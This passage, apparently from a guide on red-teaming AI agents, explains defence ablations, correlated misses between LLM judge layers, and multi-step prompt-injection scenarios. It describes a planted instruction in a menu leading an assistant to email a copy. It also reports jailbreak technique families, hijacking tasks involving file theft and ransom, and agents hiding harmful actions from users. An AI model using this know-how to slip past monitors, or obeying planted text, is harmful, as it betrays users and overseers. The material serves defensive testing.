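*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the overlap between layers that check an AI agent's actions before they run. The test set had 1,119 actions, 560 of which should be blocked. One layer used 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the text, and the others were language models acting as judges.

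| Pair of layers | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The second judge was as accurate as the first, but the two together let through nearly five times as many harmful actions as the product rule predicts. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that receive the same input. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, both layers miss with probability

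*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

For Yang's two judges, ρ is about 0.43. A judge from another company overlapped with the others about as much as judges from the same company overlapped with each other, so changing vendors does not reliably produce independent layers.

The rules added more protection because they worked differently, but they missed 52.9% of 87 harmful actions in areas they were not written to cover, such as cloud administration. Another team's set of risky commands was hard for every layer, and the rules overlapped with the judges considerably more on that set. Nobody adapted the attacks to the layers, so the 1.3% may not hold against an attacker who knows the rules.

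Yang also found that a layer's accuracy alone is a poor guide to its value in a stack. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but it stopped no additional actions in stacks that already had three judges, because the judges had caught all the relevant cases. The repair to the input filter in the example above follows the same pattern.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found a related problem when they put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model. The ASR they calculated from the individual layers was lower than the ASR they measured for the whole stack in every comparison precise enough to tell which was higher. They also calculated that the stack would refuse 60% of the harmless requests in their test, but it refused 83%.

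Testers often attack each layer with a prompt designed for that layer. The results show whether an attacker could get a certain kind of request past each layer separately, but not whether any one prompt gets past two layers, which the formula requires. Neither result predicts what happens when someone attacks the assembled system, because one layer may change the text that the next one receives.

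Two layers can fail on the same requests without sharing a flaw, because some requests are easier to get answered whatever the defence. Alotaibi and Ahmed checked this by running the same attack twice on the undefended model. Successes in the two runs had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Yang estimated that difficulty explained between 31.8% and 61.8% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on the method. Overlap therefore shows that the second layer adds less than the product rule suggests, but the tester still has to find the reason.

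### How to run a defence ablation

For the office assistant, a defence ablation, which repeats the same attacks with one layer switched off, would go roughly as follows:

1. Make a copy of the system with invented records and a mailbox that delivers nowhere, since some attacks may succeed once a layer is off.
2. Hold the attacks, settings and judge constant, as in an isolated test. Save the prompts rather than generating new ones for each run.
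3. Switch off as many layers as possible and run the attacks. An attack that fails even here can't be used to test the layers.
4. Run the attacks on the full system and record where each one stops.
5. Switch off one layer, leave everything else as it was, and run them again.
6. Compare the two runs attack by attack. An attack that failed before and succeeds now depended on that layer.
7. For each attack that still fails, record what stopped it this time.
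8. Switch the layer back on and repeat steps 5 to 7 for the next one.
9. Send harmless requests through every version of the system.

The seventh step is easy to skip because calculating the attack success rate (ASR) doesn't require it. But testers who skip it may mistake a model's failure to understand the request for real protection by a second layer.

Refusal training is the hardest layer to switch off because it is part of the model itself. A developer may have a version of the model from before safety training, but that version can differ in other ways, such as how well it follows instructions. To test only the output filter, the tester can skip the model and send the filter a stored reply it should block.

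An ablation measures a layer's contribution only against the attacks in the test. *AgentVisor* (2026) presents a defence that checks an agent's proposed tool calls. In its ablations, removing the suitability check raised the ASR for direct injections to 38.95%. For indirect injections, the important check was taint, and removing it raised the ASR to 13.33%. A test with only one type of injection would have undervalued one of the two checks.

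The ASR alone does not show whether the agent still completes the user's task, so this is worth measuring too. *AgentVisor* also has a component that removes the attacker's task and lets the agent continue with the user's. With this component, the agent completed 85.56% of users' tasks during direct injections, compared with none when the system blocked suspicious calls instead.

### When switching off a layer changes nothing

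Suppose 100 attacks all succeed against the office assistant when every layer is off. The tester then tries each combination of layers and gets these invented results:

| Layers switched off | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Input filter | 15% |
| Refusal training | 10% |
| Output filter | 5% |
| Input filter and output filter | 25% |
| Refusal training and output filter | 20% |
| Input filter and refusal training | 60% |
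| All three | 100% |

When the output filter is the only layer left, it stops 40 of the 100 attacks. Switching it off while the other layers are on doesn't change the attack success rate (ASR), because each of those 40 attacks is also caught by at least one other layer. A developer might remove the filter to save time and money, but if the input filter later broke, the ASR would be 25% instead of 15%.

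Counting the attacks each layer blocks in the full system is also misleading, because it can overstate how much an early layer adds. Of 100 attacks, the input filter, which comes first, stops 80, refusal training stops 15 of the remaining 20, and the output filter stops none. Yet switching off the input filter raises the ASR by only 10 points, because the later layers catch 70 of the 80 attacks it would have stopped.

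As with techniques inside a prompt, removing layers one at a time doesn't reveal which layers can replace each other. If an attack works on the undefended system but still fails whichever single layer is removed, the tester has to switch off layers in pairs.

Three layers can be switched on or off in eight combinations, but ten layers have 1,024. Testers can use fewer runs by following each attack through the system. If the input filter stops the attack, they switch that filter off and try again. If the model then refuses, they switch off both layers, and continue until the attack succeeds. This takes at most one extra run per layer and identifies every layer that would have caught the attack.

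The shortcut assumes that the layers don't affect one another. A filter that only accepts or rejects a message fits this assumption, but spotlighting does not, because it changes the text that the model reads. Random variation is another problem, since an attack that succeeds after a layer is removed might have succeeded on a second attempt with the layer in place. For these systems, the tester needs to run the most important combinations repeatedly.

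A result may stay unchanged because two layers overlap, because the attack never reached the layer, or because the system doesn't act on the layer's decision. The records from step 7 help to distinguish these cases.

### What "switched off" means

A layer's measured contribution also depends on what happens to the messages it would have checked. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) showed this in *Deletion Is Not Substitution* with BARBICAN, their research group's system for checking agents' tool calls. Its early layers handle clear cases and send borderline ones to a classifier. In a test of 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks, 7,453 reached the classifier.

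They switched off the classifier in three ways and counted how many of the system's final decisions changed:

| What happens to the borderline prompts | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Treated as allowed, subject to later checks | 674 |
| Left unresolved, so the system blocks them by default unless another rule releases them | 135 |
| Treated as attacks, as the system does when the classifier is unavailable | 12 |

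All three are reasonable meanings of "off", yet the largest figure is 56 times the smallest. Most of the 674 changes occurred because the prompts lost their borderline status and so no longer faced strict default blocking. A developer who attributed all 674 to the classifier would greatly overestimate its effect.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş suggest a second test in which the layer stays on but always gives the same answer. Making the classifier call every borderline prompt an attack changed 12 decisions, all for the better, while making it call them all harmless changed 140, all for the worse. A classifier in that position could therefore affect at most 152 decisions. All 152 concerned attacks, so a perfect classifier could do no better than one that always answered "attack".

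A much stronger classifier, installed next, changed only 16 decisions. A better component doesn't help much if the system hardly uses its answers, and the rules after this classifier released none of the 202 harmless borderline prompts it correctly identified. The same classifier changed 1,015 decisions when it was placed in an earlier layer.

This partly reflects BARBICAN's strict default rules, and most of the test prompts came from the project's own generator. In a simulated system made from public classifiers, where about half the borderline prompts were attacks and half were harmless, the two kinds of test gave similar figures. Testers can't know in advance which situation they are in, and the fixed-answer test needs only two more runs. Testers would also help readers by stating what they meant by "off". Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed 19 published layered defences. Sixteen were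 tested by removing or isolating layers, but only one came with a clear statement of what happened to the removed layer's inputs.

### STEER-Bench

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) built ablation into the design of STEER-Bench, a benchmark for agents that operate websites and other tools for a user. Some of these agents plan before they read any web content, so that a malicious page can't add new steps. But the plan needs branches, such as "buy the item if it costs at most $50". An attacker who gets a false price onto the page can steer the agent into the wrong branch without giving it an instruction.

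The COBRA defence attaches limits to each branch in advance, then checks the agent's web requests and tool calls against those limits. For example, if the active limits allow a payment of $40, COBRA blocks a request to pay $80.

The benchmark has 101 tasks, some of which run in several configurations, giving 199 attack cases. These are grouped into nine suites by the property each attack is meant to violate. Zingrillo and colleagues ran each suite twice, once with all of COBRA and once with only the relevant protection switched off.

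| Protection switched off | Attack cases | ASR with full COBRA | ASR with protection off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on values in web requests | 26 | 0% | 100% |
| Limits on sites and operations | 24 | 0% | 100% |
| Limits shared between web requests and tool calls | 72 | 0% | 100% |
| Expiry of permissions when a branch ends | 10 | 0% | 100% |
| Detection of changed site or tool descriptions | 5 | 0% | 80% |
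| Limits combined across nested branches | 5 | 0% | 80% |
| Checks on tool calls | 15 | 0% | 67% |
| Separation of the plan from web content | 9 | 0% | 67% |
| Checks on where a value came from | 33 | 0% | 55% |

In four suites, every attack succeeded once the protection was off, which shows that the attacks work and that nothing else in the system stops them. In the other five suites, other checks still blocked about 25 attacks in total. The 55% in the last row therefore means that COBRA has a second defence against some of those attacks, not that checking a value's origin is less useful than the other protections. To find out how good the origin check is, a tester would have to switch off the second check as well.

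The suite on shared limits is especially useful because it tests two channels together, with attacks that move an operation from a web request to a tool call or the reverse. With the shared limits off, all 72 attacks succeeded even though the other components were still on. Testing each channel separately could miss this weakness.

Another suite places the attack inside four nested branches, where limits from every level should still apply. Four of its five attacks succeeded when COBRA stopped combining those limits. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the protection can matter. Combining and expiring limits also led COBRA to block legitimate actions in four of 138 runs without an attack, all in this suite and the one on expiring permissions.

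Zingrillo and colleagues built both the defence and the benchmark, and each suite tests a property COBRA was designed to protect. They also count an attack as successful when the harmful action breaks the active limits, even if the attacker doesn't achieve a larger goal. The ablations are good evidence that the components work as intended, but the 0% attack success rate is much weaker evidence about attacks the designers didn't think of.

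They therefore ran COBRA on other groups' benchmarks too, and one of these tests shows how to get around masking. On OS-Harm, separating the plan from web content already stopped all 51 injections, so the check on web requests had no attacks left to block. To test that check, they instructed an agent to follow the injected text. In the 21 cases that involved unauthorised web requests, every request succeeded without the check and none succeeded with it. The other 30 attacks used channels such as email that the check doesn't inspect, so it would not stop them if the separation failed.

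### Attacks designed for several layers

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) reported in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* that, on one dataset, existing attacks had an ASR of 0% against a layered pipeline, while STACK, an attack designed for the pipeline's layers, had an ASR of 71%. They built the pipeline themselves, probably from much smaller models than commercial systems use, so the 71% is not an estimate for any product. But they let its filters wrongly block up to 15% of harmless requests, which is more than most companies could accept and should have made the defence stronger.

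A low success rate for existing attacks doesn't show that a layered system will withstand an attacker who studies it. McKenzie and colleagues recommend testing layered systems with attacks designed to get past several layers. Ablation is a useful first step because it shows, without any new attack, which layers the system depends on.

### Hiding the layer from users and showing it to testers

McKenzie and colleagues also advise developers not to reveal which component blocked a request. Refusals should have the same format and take about the same time wherever they come from. Otherwise, an attacker can learn from each failed attempt which layer to work on next. Timing may be harder to match than wording, because an input filter can reject a message almost immediately, while an output filter has to wait for the model's answer.

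Testers need exactly the information that the refusal should hide. The two needs don't conflict if the system sends users a uniform refusal and keeps a detailed internal log. For each attempt, the log should record:

- what each layer received, and its score, threshold and decision;
- what the system did with that decision;
- which layers did not run;
- which version of each model answered.

Recording a layer's decision separately from the system's action would reveal a problem like BARBICAN's, where the classifier was right but the system did not act on its decision. It also lets testers count ambiguous decisions in more than one way. One of Yang's judges sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human for review. This judge missed 1.4% of the actions if a review counts as a catch, and 9.8% if it counts as a miss. Which figure is right depends on whether a person is available to review the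 actions.

The model version belongs in the log because a provider may change it during a test. Yang requested one version for a judge but got another in 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign was the recorded version name. In an ablation, such a change could be mistaken for the effect of switching off a layer.

Some systems cannot run every layer on every request, but a test copy often can. In the copy, the tester lets each filter record its decision without blocking anything, so one run shows which filters would have caught the attack. The output filter still needs an answer to check. The test copy must not be able to cause real harm, and developers should restrict who can read its logs, which will contain attack prompts and possibly private data.

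Outside testers usually receive only the uniform refusal. They can measure the ASR of the whole system and check whether response times reveal which layer refused, but they can't reliably tell which layer held unless the developer shares the logs for their test accounts or runs the ablations for them.

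## Testing scenarios with several steps

Some failures depend on what happened earlier in a session or in a previous one, so no single prompt can expose them. To find them, a tester has to run the steps in order.

### Failures that depend on an earlier step

A user can get information over several messages that the system would refuse to give in one answer. The office assistant may refuse to list the colleagues who are on sick leave, but still answer separate questions about who missed Monday's meeting, whose work needs covering and until when. An input filter that checks one message at a time would not block any of these questions.

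Stored memory can delay the effect of an attack. If the assistant saves notes between sessions, a planted instruction may enter the notes on Monday and take effect on Thursday, when the user asks about something else. If the test ends on Monday, the attack would appear to have failed. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, which maps known incidents to stages of an attack, includes cases where planted instructions survived from one session to the next. The incidents have also grown from two or three stages in 2023 to as many as five.

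Tools bring text into a conversation after it has begun. If a tester pastes the same text into a prompt instead, the test skips the part of the system that fetches outside text and marks it as untrusted.

Permissions can outlast the step that needed them. For example, if the user approves one email and the assistant keeps the approval open, a later step can send an email the user never saw. Both steps look fine when tested separately, because the first has approval and the second, with no earlier approval open, would ask for it. A limit can also stop being applied when an operation moves between channels, as in STEER-Bench's cross-channel suite.

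In a system with several agents, one agent's output becomes another's input, and the second agent may trust it more than it would trust a web page. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a system of six agents. Instructions hidden in messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, attacks that spread from agent to agent 28%, and instructions planted in replies from an outside service 44%. The paper still rates the spreading attacks as the most damaging, because one compromised agent can bring down the whole system.

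### A scenario with harmless content

Testers can study most of these failures without dangerous material. Suppose a user asks the assistant to read this week's canteen menu and email it to a lunch group. The tester has added a line to the menu with an instruction to send a copy to a second address, a test mailbox. The menu is harmless, but the user never asked for the copy. If the assistant sends the copy, it has used its email tool on the instructions of a document rather than the user.

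| Step | What the tester records | Defence checked |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant opens the menu | Whether the planted sentence reaches the model | Screening of outside text |
| The model prepares the email | Whether it adds the second address | Training to treat documents as data |
| The model calls the email tool | Whether the tool sends the copy | Check on recipients the user did not name |
| The assistant reports back | Whether it mentions the copy | Review of the final reply |

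The last step cannot stop the email, but it affects whether anyone notices.

Two controls help interpret the results. The first runs the scenario with the original menu to check whether the assistant ever adds recipients without an attack. In the second, the user asks for the copy, which shows whether the assistant can send one at all.

The first row is easy to overlook. In WASP, a benchmark for web agents, one task was to comment on an issue in a software project, and the attack was in the issue's description. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent could post the comment without reading the description, so a safe result might only mean that the agent never read the attack. The paper replaces the task with one where the correct comment depends on the description. In the canteen scenario, the user could ask the assistant to put Thursday's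 dish in the subject line, so that it has to read the menu.

### Scoring each stage

Suppose the planted sentence gets past the screening in 90% of runs. The model adds the second address in half of those runs, and the tool sends the copy in 20% of the runs where the model tries. In 1,000 runs, this gives:

| Defence | Runs that reach it | Runs that get past it | Conditional success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
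| Screening of the document | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| The model's training | 900 | 450 | 50% |
| Check on recipients | 450 | 90 | 20% |

The end-to-end ASR is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 9%. Unlike multiplying average miss rates, this calculation doesn't require the layers to fail independently, because each rate is measured only on the runs that got past the previous defence.

The 9% depends mostly on the check on recipients, since the screening stops almost nothing and the model obeys the document half the time. A developer who sees only the 9% may think the system is fairly secure and not realize that relaxing this check, perhaps to let the assistant write to new customers, could raise the ASR to 45%. A system with rates of 30%, 30% and 100% would also score 9%, but there the check on recipients would be the part to repair.

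Real agents can have equal scores for different reasons too. Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *RedTeamCUA*, tested agents that operate a computer, with hostile text planted in forum posts, chat messages and shared files. They have since added newer models. For 50 tasks, they read through the runs and sorted the outcomes:

| Agent | Never reached the text | Ignored it | Tried but did not finish | Detected the attack | Attack succeeded |
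|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Operator (OpenAI), with a user who approves everything | 11 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 21 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 both have an attack success rate of 50%. But in 22 of the 25 attacks that failed against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got lost or could not finish the task, so better computer skills alone might have made it much less safe. Opus 4.6 reached the planted text every time and recognised half of the attacks.

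Counting attempts as well as completed attacks helps reveal this kind of accidental safety. With the text planted on a forum, GPT-4o tried to carry out 88% of the attacks meant to steal files and completed none. Similarly, WASP's intermediate ASR counts runs in which the agent turns to the attacker's task at any point, and its end-to-end ASR counts runs in which the agent completes that task (*Meta-SecAlign*, 2025).

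*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to eight models on nine simulated websites. Agents engaged with planted pop-ups in 52.4% of runs, but the attacks achieved their goal in only 17.1%. A model that rarely engages with planted content can still be vulnerable to other attacks. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 engaged with planted page content in at most 5.4% of runs for any type of attack, yet instructions added to the user's own message succeeded against both about a third of the time.

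Huang and colleagues judge whether an attack succeeded from the recorded state of the website, not from the agent's account. They distinguish attacks that never took effect from attacks whose effects the agent undid before the end. Because an attack can do damage without reaching its goal, they also measure whether agents complete the user's task. Agents completed 61.9% of users' tasks without an attack and 44.4% under attack.

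The tester should also mark the first action that a defence could reasonably have blocked. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) notes that confirming an attack succeeded over a whole run does not identify that action. Here, opening the menu is normal, and the first action that deserves blocking is the call to the email tool with two addresses.

### Starting in the middle

Testers can save time by starting the system directly at the stage they want to test. However, the attack success rate measured this way can differ from the rate when the system goes through the earlier stages first, even if the defence is the same.

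One reason is selection. Suppose half of the planted sentences are persuasive and half are clumsy, and a second model checks recipients by reading the assistant's reason for adding an address.

| | Persuasive sentences | Clumsy sentences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model adds the address | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Check lets the copy through | 24% | 4% | 14% |

From a clean start, the tester tries inputs with and without a persuasive sentence equally often and finds that the check fails 14% of the time. When the steps run in sequence, 80% of the runs that reach the check contain a persuasive sentence, so the check fails 0.8 × 24% + 0.2 × 4% = 20% of the time. Multiplying the clean-start rates would give an end-to-end ASR of 6.3% instead of the actual 9%.

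An agent's history can also affect what it does next. It may carry on if it has already drafted an email to both addresses, or object again if it objected earlier. For a clean start, the tester has to supply a history that the agent might never have produced itself.

Liao and colleagues ran the same 50 tasks both ways:

| Agent | ASR starting at the planted text | ASR starting from the beginning |
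|---|---|---|
| Operator | 46% | 10% |
| Operator, with a user who approves everything | 94% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 50% |

They attribute the gap largely to limited capability, such as failing to find the right page. Their counts support this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but less well for Operator with the approving user. That agent reached the planted text in 39 runs, and the attack succeeded in 21 of them (54%), still far below 94%. In most of the other 18 runs, the agent ignored the text.

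The sequence of steps may have changed how Operator responded, but there are more ordinary explanations. Liao and colleagues chose these tasks because they had produced the highest ASRs from a clean start, so some of those rates would probably fall in any repeat. The clean-start tests also counted an attack as successful if any of three runs succeeded, which would widen the gap if the end-to-end rates come from single runs.

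Starting tests from the beginning is still useful for anticipating what a more capable agent might do. Claude Opus 4.5 rarely got lost, and attacks on it succeeded in 38 of 46 tasks (83%) when started this way.

### Government tests of agent hijacking

Agent hijacking is another name for indirect prompt injection against an agent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it with the UK AI Security Institute, using an agent based on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes the work. The tests ran in AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, Slack and a bank. Each scenario pairs a user's task with an injection task, and a hijack succeeds if the agent completes the injection task. (Other testers can run AgentDojo through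 a UK government library, as Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* page explains.)

Red-teamers from the two institutes developed new attacks on some of the workspace tasks and tested them on others, so the attacks could not simply have been fitted to the test tasks. The strongest existing attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 11%, and the strongest new one reached 81%. The 11% had mostly measured how well the model resisted known attacks. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

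CAISI then looked at five injection tasks separately. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger. The most elaborate was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The average ASR was 57%, but running a malicious script succeeded often and the file theft rarely. The theft needs several actions in a row, so some attempts may have failed because the agent began following the injected instructions but couldn't finish. CAISI counted only completed tasks as successes, so its scores don't show how often this happened.

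With 25 attempts at each attack, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed. The remaining 20% of failures must therefore come from attacks with a much lower chance per attempt, probably below one in ten. A tester would want to know whether a defence stops those attacks or the agent can't do the task.

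Both institutes also took part in a much larger study with the security company Gray Swan and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, across 41 scenarios with agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. The ASR ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attackers succeeded against every model at least once.

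Every scenario opened with a conversation that the organisers had prepared, and the agent had one turn to respond, in which it could make several tool calls if needed. The results therefore measure how often attacks succeeded when each began from this prepared state. Attackers could read the whole conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause, information that real attackers seldom have.

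Most scenarios had two stages. A program checked whether the agent performed the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the final reply hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 hid the action in 23.7% of the cases where it performed it, so it must have performed it in about 2% of attempts. For readers concerned with the action itself, hidden or not, the difference between the models is therefore about eightfold, compared with 17-fold in the published rates. These figures are approximate because nine scenarios used only one of the two judges.

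These models are no longer current. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026.

### When players choose their own attacks

In a competition, players choose what to try, on which task and for how long, and Dziemian and colleagues warn that uneven effort affects the rates they report. The difficulty is clearer in the classroom challenge that Giarrusso and colleagues ran, because they labelled the techniques in each conversation by hand. The tasks included drawing out a private fact, a biased statement or a hidden word.

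| Family of techniques | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| False or gradually escalating context | 198 | 17.2% |
| Personas and fictional scenes | 696 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 14.4% |
| Overload and distraction | 289 | 13.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 11.9% |
| Claims of special privilege | 100 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and disguise | 139 | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 6.4% |

The rows overlap because most conversations mixed techniques. When students used a single technique, it was most often an innocent-sounding context for the request, though they combined this with other techniques nearly five times as often. Role-play was the most common technique in mixed attacks. Gradual escalation over several turns succeeded in a third of the conversations where students used it alone.

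The increase in success rate from 6.4% to 33% with gradual escalation may not be an effect of the technique, because the students chose when to use it, and their choices alone can create such a gap. For example, half of the attempts on an easy task and a tenth of those on a hard task might succeed regardless of which of two techniques is used. If students then used one technique mostly on the easy task and the other mostly on the hard task, the first would have a higher success rate even though neither had any effect.

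| | Attempts on the easy task | Attempts on the hard task | Total successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique A | 30 | 10 | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Technique B | 10 | 30 | 8 of 40 (20%) |

Technique A looks twice as good because people used it more on the easy task. This distortion is a serious concern for the real challenge, which also had one unusually easy task.

The order of attempts can also distort the results. Students who mix techniques only after a simple attempt has failed will use mixtures mostly on the harder cases, which makes mixing look less effective than it is. Students who keep repeating whatever just worked have the opposite effect. The labels cover whole conversations, so a technique used in the first message is partly credited with a success that the third message may have caused. Assigning techniques to students at random and labelling each message would solve most of this,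 but the attacks would be less natural.

Success rates from conversations also don't carry over to systems with tools. *AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026) found that tool access changed which harmful behaviours a model was vulnerable to, raising the ASR of one multi-turn attack and lowering the ASR of two others.

### What scenarios cost

Scenarios are slow to run. In Huang and colleagues' tests, an average run took between 64 seconds and five minutes, depending on the model. They found that the averages stabilized after about 75 runs per website, or 675 runs per model. Running all 675 one after another would take between 12 and 56 hours.

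Results also vary between repeated evaluations. When Huang and colleagues evaluated one model three times, with 900 runs each time, the ASR was 14.6%, 12.1% and 11.0%. When they removed parts of their automated attacker, it was 10.3%, 11.3% and 12.0%. They compare these figures with the 14.6%, but most of the difference disappears when the figures are compared with the other two full evaluations. In the Gray Swan competition, many successful attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the same model, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

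Scoring by stage can save many runs. Suppose a developer retrains the model in the canteen scenario, and it now adds the second address in 25% of the runs that reach that step, down from 50%. The end-to-end ASR falls from 9% to 4.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, a tester needs about 480 runs before the retraining and 480 after, which take 80 hours at five minutes each. A tester who records whether the model added the address needs only about 60 full runs before and 60 after, because a fall from 50% to 25% is much easier to detect.

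The hardest drawback to reduce is the number of possible causes of a failure. If the copy of the menu goes out, the planted sentence may have been persuasive, an old approval may still have been open, a saved note may have contained the address, or the check on recipients may have a bug. The fault may even lie in the test environment. CAISI's staff had to fix bugs in AgentDojo's standard scenarios before relying on them. Stage scores narrow the search to one part of the run, but the tester still has to simplify the scenario to find the cause.

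## Building a test programme from both kinds of test

Isolated tests should normally come first, because they take little effort and make later results easier to interpret. If translation alone gets past the office assistant, combined prompts that include translation will often succeed for the same reason, and a tester who starts with them will spend days rediscovering one weakness.

A workable order is:

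| Stage | What the tester runs | Decision at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Plain harmful requests and matching harmless ones | Are the judge and the plain refusals good enough to continue? |
| Isolated tests | Every technique alone | Which techniques need a repair now, and which zeros need a closer look? |
| Combinations | A planned sample | Which prompts beat their best part, and do they still do so on new requests? |
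| Scenarios | Sequences of steps taken from the threat model | Which stage let the attack through? |
| Reduction | Shorter versions of each combined failure | What is the smallest cause that still works? |
| Repair | Defence ablations, then a change to one layer | Which layer should have stopped this cause? |
| Rerun | The isolated, combined and harmless cases | Release, or go back to reduction? |

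A threat model lists who might attack the system, what they can reach and what they want. For the office assistant, one entry might be an outsider who can email an employee but can't write to the assistant directly. The scenario should therefore start with an incoming email.

The threat model rarely determines which techniques to use. According to the documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building and testing AI agents, an attack's success depends on the strategy, the goal and the target together, and the type of risk does not reliably indicate which strategy to use. The documentation suggests starting with one strategy that adapts over several turns and one that follows a fixed script.

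### What twelve techniques cost

Suppose a tester has twelve techniques and 100 requests, and can make five attempts at each request with each version of the prompt. Each version then takes 500 attempts. The last column is calculated for attempts that take ten seconds each and run one after another.

| Versions of the prompt | Number | Attempts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each technique alone | 12 | 6,000 | 17 hours |
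| Pairs, ignoring order | 66 | 33,000 | 4 days |
| Pairs, in both orders | 132 | 66,000 | 8 days |
| Every subset, ignoring order | 4,096 | 2,048,000 | 237 days |

The 4,096 subsets include the plain request, the single techniques and the pairs. If order matters in the larger subsets too, there are about 1.3 billion versions. Running attempts in parallel saves time but not money, and every rerun after a repair adds to the cost.

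All twelve isolated tests are therefore affordable, and so perhaps are all the pairs. Anything larger needs a sample.

### Covering arrays

Software testers have the same problem with settings that interact. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a panel with 34 on/off switches. The switches can be set in about 17 billion ways, but 33 tests are enough to include every combination of positions for any three switches.

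The method uses a covering array, a table with one row per test and one column per factor. For factors that are either on or off, Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, define an array of strength *t* as one in which any *t* columns contain all 2^*t* patterns of on and off somewhere among the rows. A pairwise array has strength 2. For three techniques, four prompts are enough:

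| Prompt | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

For any two columns, one row has neither technique, one has only the first of the two, one has only the second and one has both. But no prompt contains a single technique by itself, so a covering array doesn't replace isolated tests. The third prompt, for example, counts as "A without B" but also contains C.

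The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. For twelve techniques, seven prompts can cover all 66 pairs in this sense.

The method relies on most failures having simple causes. In the NASA application that Kuhn and colleagues describe, single values triggered 67% of failures, combinations of at most two values triggered 93%, and combinations of at most three triggered 98%. Across all the systems they discuss, no failure needed a combination of more than six values. They still warn that pairwise testing can miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more. *Better Safe Than Sorry! Automated Identification of Functionality-Breaking Security-Configuration Rules* (2023) states that pairwise (strength 2) testing reliably finds only faults caused by two or fewer settings.

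These figures come from ordinary software. Nobody has established that attacks on language models follow a similar distribution, so a tester should treat that as a working assumption.

### Why the guarantee is weaker for attack prompts

A pairwise array guarantees that each of the 66 pairs of techniques appears together in some prompt. A single prompt with all twelve techniques would satisfy that part of the definition, but the model probably couldn't read it. The seven-prompt array is not much better, since one way to build it uses the plain request and six prompts with about eight techniques each.

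Crowding is less of a problem in ordinary software, because a bug that needs two settings will often appear whatever the other settings are. In an attack prompt, a third technique may erase one of the other two or make the request unreadable. The tester should therefore limit the number of techniques per prompt. If each prompt uses at most three, 24 prompts are enough to include every pair, and each technique appears in six prompts.

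Even then, the array describes what the tester tried to put into the prompt. Rewriting can remove a technique, as it often did for Bugnot and colleagues, so the tester has to check the final text and count a pair as covered only if both techniques are still there.

Random model output weakens the guarantee further. In a deterministic program, one test of a faulty pair finds the fault. But if a pair of attack techniques succeeds against a model 20% of the time, the tester needs 14 independent attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. Coverage is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts per pair.

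A standard covering array also does not account for the order of techniques. If the tester runs each of the 24 prompts with its techniques in both forward and reverse order, the resulting 48 prompts contain all 132 ordered pairs. At 500 attempts per prompt, this takes 24,000 attempts, compared with 66,000 for testing each ordered pair separately. However, every prompt contains a third technique, so the tests may miss a pair that works only by itself.

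To test the order of steps in a scenario, Kuhn and colleagues describe sequence-covering arrays, which are sets of tests that together include any *t* events in every possible order, sometimes with other events between them. With twelve events, 16 tests cover every order of any three. In one real system, testers had to start a computer, open an application, run a scan and connect five devices. These eight steps had 40,320 possible orders, of which about 7,000 were valid and different enough to matter, and the final plan had 19 tests. A tester could use the same method for an assistant that opens a file, saves a note, gets an approval and sends an email.

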